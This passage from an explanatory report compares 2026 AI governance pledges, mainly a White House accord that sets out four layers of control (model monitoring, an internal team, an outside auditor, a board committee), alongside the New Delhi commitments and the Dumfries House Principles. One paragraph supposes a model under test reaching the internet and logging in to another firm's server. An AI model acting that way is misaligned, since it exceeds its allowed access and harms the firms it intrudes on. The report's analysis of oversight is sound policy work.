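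DFRLab also credited the summit with giving countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia a central role for the first time, though in Komaitis's view they shaped the tone of AI governance more than its substance. India pursues computing power by other means, including subsidised chips at home and the separate charter on sharing AI resources. The two pledges cover reporting and testing, so it would be slightly unfair to fault them for not redistributing chips.

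The complaint about decisions is harder to answer, because the companies could have let governments, unions or universities choose some of the questions for the usage reports without giving up any chips or private data. Anthropic's trial with outside researchers suggests this is feasible.

### The White House Joint Commitment

Some of the missing subjects appeared seven months later in a pledge to the US government, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The pledge, which has fewer than 400 words, is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

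The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described in detail:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking other systems
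- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them

Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the internet and logs in to another firm's server. The first layer should block the model or raise an alarm. If no alarm sounds, the internal team should find out why. The auditor should notice if the team has missed the fault or played it down, and the board committee should make sure managers fix it even if that delays a profitable release.

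The pledges' weak point is that the auditor tests whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A firm with lax controls that work as designed could pass an audit that a firm with ambitious controls that sometimes fail might not. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this problem. Elon Musk of xAI described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". In Webindia123's account, the auditors' findings go to the board committee, with no mention of publishing them, so outsiders might learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

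The first version had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

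The companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, which is slightly odd. There are no agreed rules for the auditors either. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argued that the accord needs such rules, partly because careless firms could otherwise undercut careful ones. He would benefit from them, but the worry is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

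Accounts differ on how firm the new dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them binding deadlines but said the consequences of missing one are unknown. Stan more accurately described the pledges as still voluntary. Trump had called the accord "morally binding" in September, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no mechanism to enforce it. The signed text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

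Reactions in the United States ranged from cautious approval to dismissal. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions unanswered. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps. They quoted Alex Pascal, head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that an audit would not prevent incidents and that nobody could punish a company for breaking the accord. But he said companies cannot simply ignore such codes, especially as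 calls for regulation grow.

Nothing suggests that the New Delhi commitments led to the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presented it as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected the clause on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The idea reportedly came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, he discussed it with the Speaker of the House of Representatives at a state dinner for the Chinese president, then circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the others signed.

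The objection about power is stronger for the Joint Commitment than for the New Delhi pledges because its main author heads a company it covers, although Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials reportedly helped to shape it. More than 30 people attended the meeting, most of them from the technology industry. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, even though both are on the New Delhi list.

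### The Dumfries House Principles

The next text came from Britain and was closer to a statement of values. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December.

Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarised the summit's 10 principles. Under these principles, AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design. Humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology. The principles also describe caution at the frontier as common sense and call for fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work, and wider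 access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

The Dumfries House Principles cover more of the New Delhi critics' concerns than the Joint Commitment does, including the concentration of power. They are also much vaguer, so a company could delay a model for a week or a year and describe either delay as caution. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is to offer values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes human responsibility as central to the principles, amid growing doubts about whether people can keep control of powerful systems.

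It is unclear whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the process, instead wrote that participants from these companies and Amazon had contributed to the text. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. It is safest to follow the foundation's wording and describe these companies as contributors.

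People from universities, civil society and philanthropy also contributed, which partly answers the complaint about who took part. But the talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence anyone had. The foundation does not mention trade unions among the participants.

### What the later pledges add

The three texts differ most in what an outsider could check.

| | New Delhi commitments | Joint Commitment | Dumfries House Principles |
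|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usage data and language testing | Dangerous capabilities, alignment and hacking | Broad values, from human accountability to fair sharing |
| Companies | At least 11, from three countries | Six, all American | Contributors but no published list of signatories |
| Outside verification | None required | An auditor for each company, with no reported duty to publish the findings | None |
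| Deadlines | June 2027, for usage findings only | First steps by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, though "morally binding" to Trump | Voluntary |

On loss of control, the Joint Commitment is the most useful of the three because it gives named groups of people specific tasks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have joined both it and the New Delhi commitments. xAI signed the Joint Commitment in Washington but is not on the New Delhi list. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, the four Indian developers and the Chinese laboratories have not joined the Joint Commitment.

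It also covers part of the national security gap, namely the risk that a model helps someone with a cyberattack or with biological or chemical weapons. The published accounts do not mention how armies or intelligence agencies use AI.

The Joint Commitment has the opposite weakness to the New Delhi pledges, because none of its four layers mentions language. An auditor could confirm that a model's safeguards work in English without testing them in Telugu, where they may be weaker. A company that has joined both could give its auditor the multilingual tests it builds under the evaluation pledge. This would close the gap with little extra work and give the evaluation pledge the outside check it lacks.

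The Joint Commitment's four layers still do not include child safety, and the reported Dumfries House Principles mention young people only in connection with education. Legislation may cover child safety before the pledges do. Duball reports that American state legislatures are already working on rules for chatbots. LaCasse reports that in early December Bill Gates asked Congress for an AI law that would include protections for children and a dedicated regulator.
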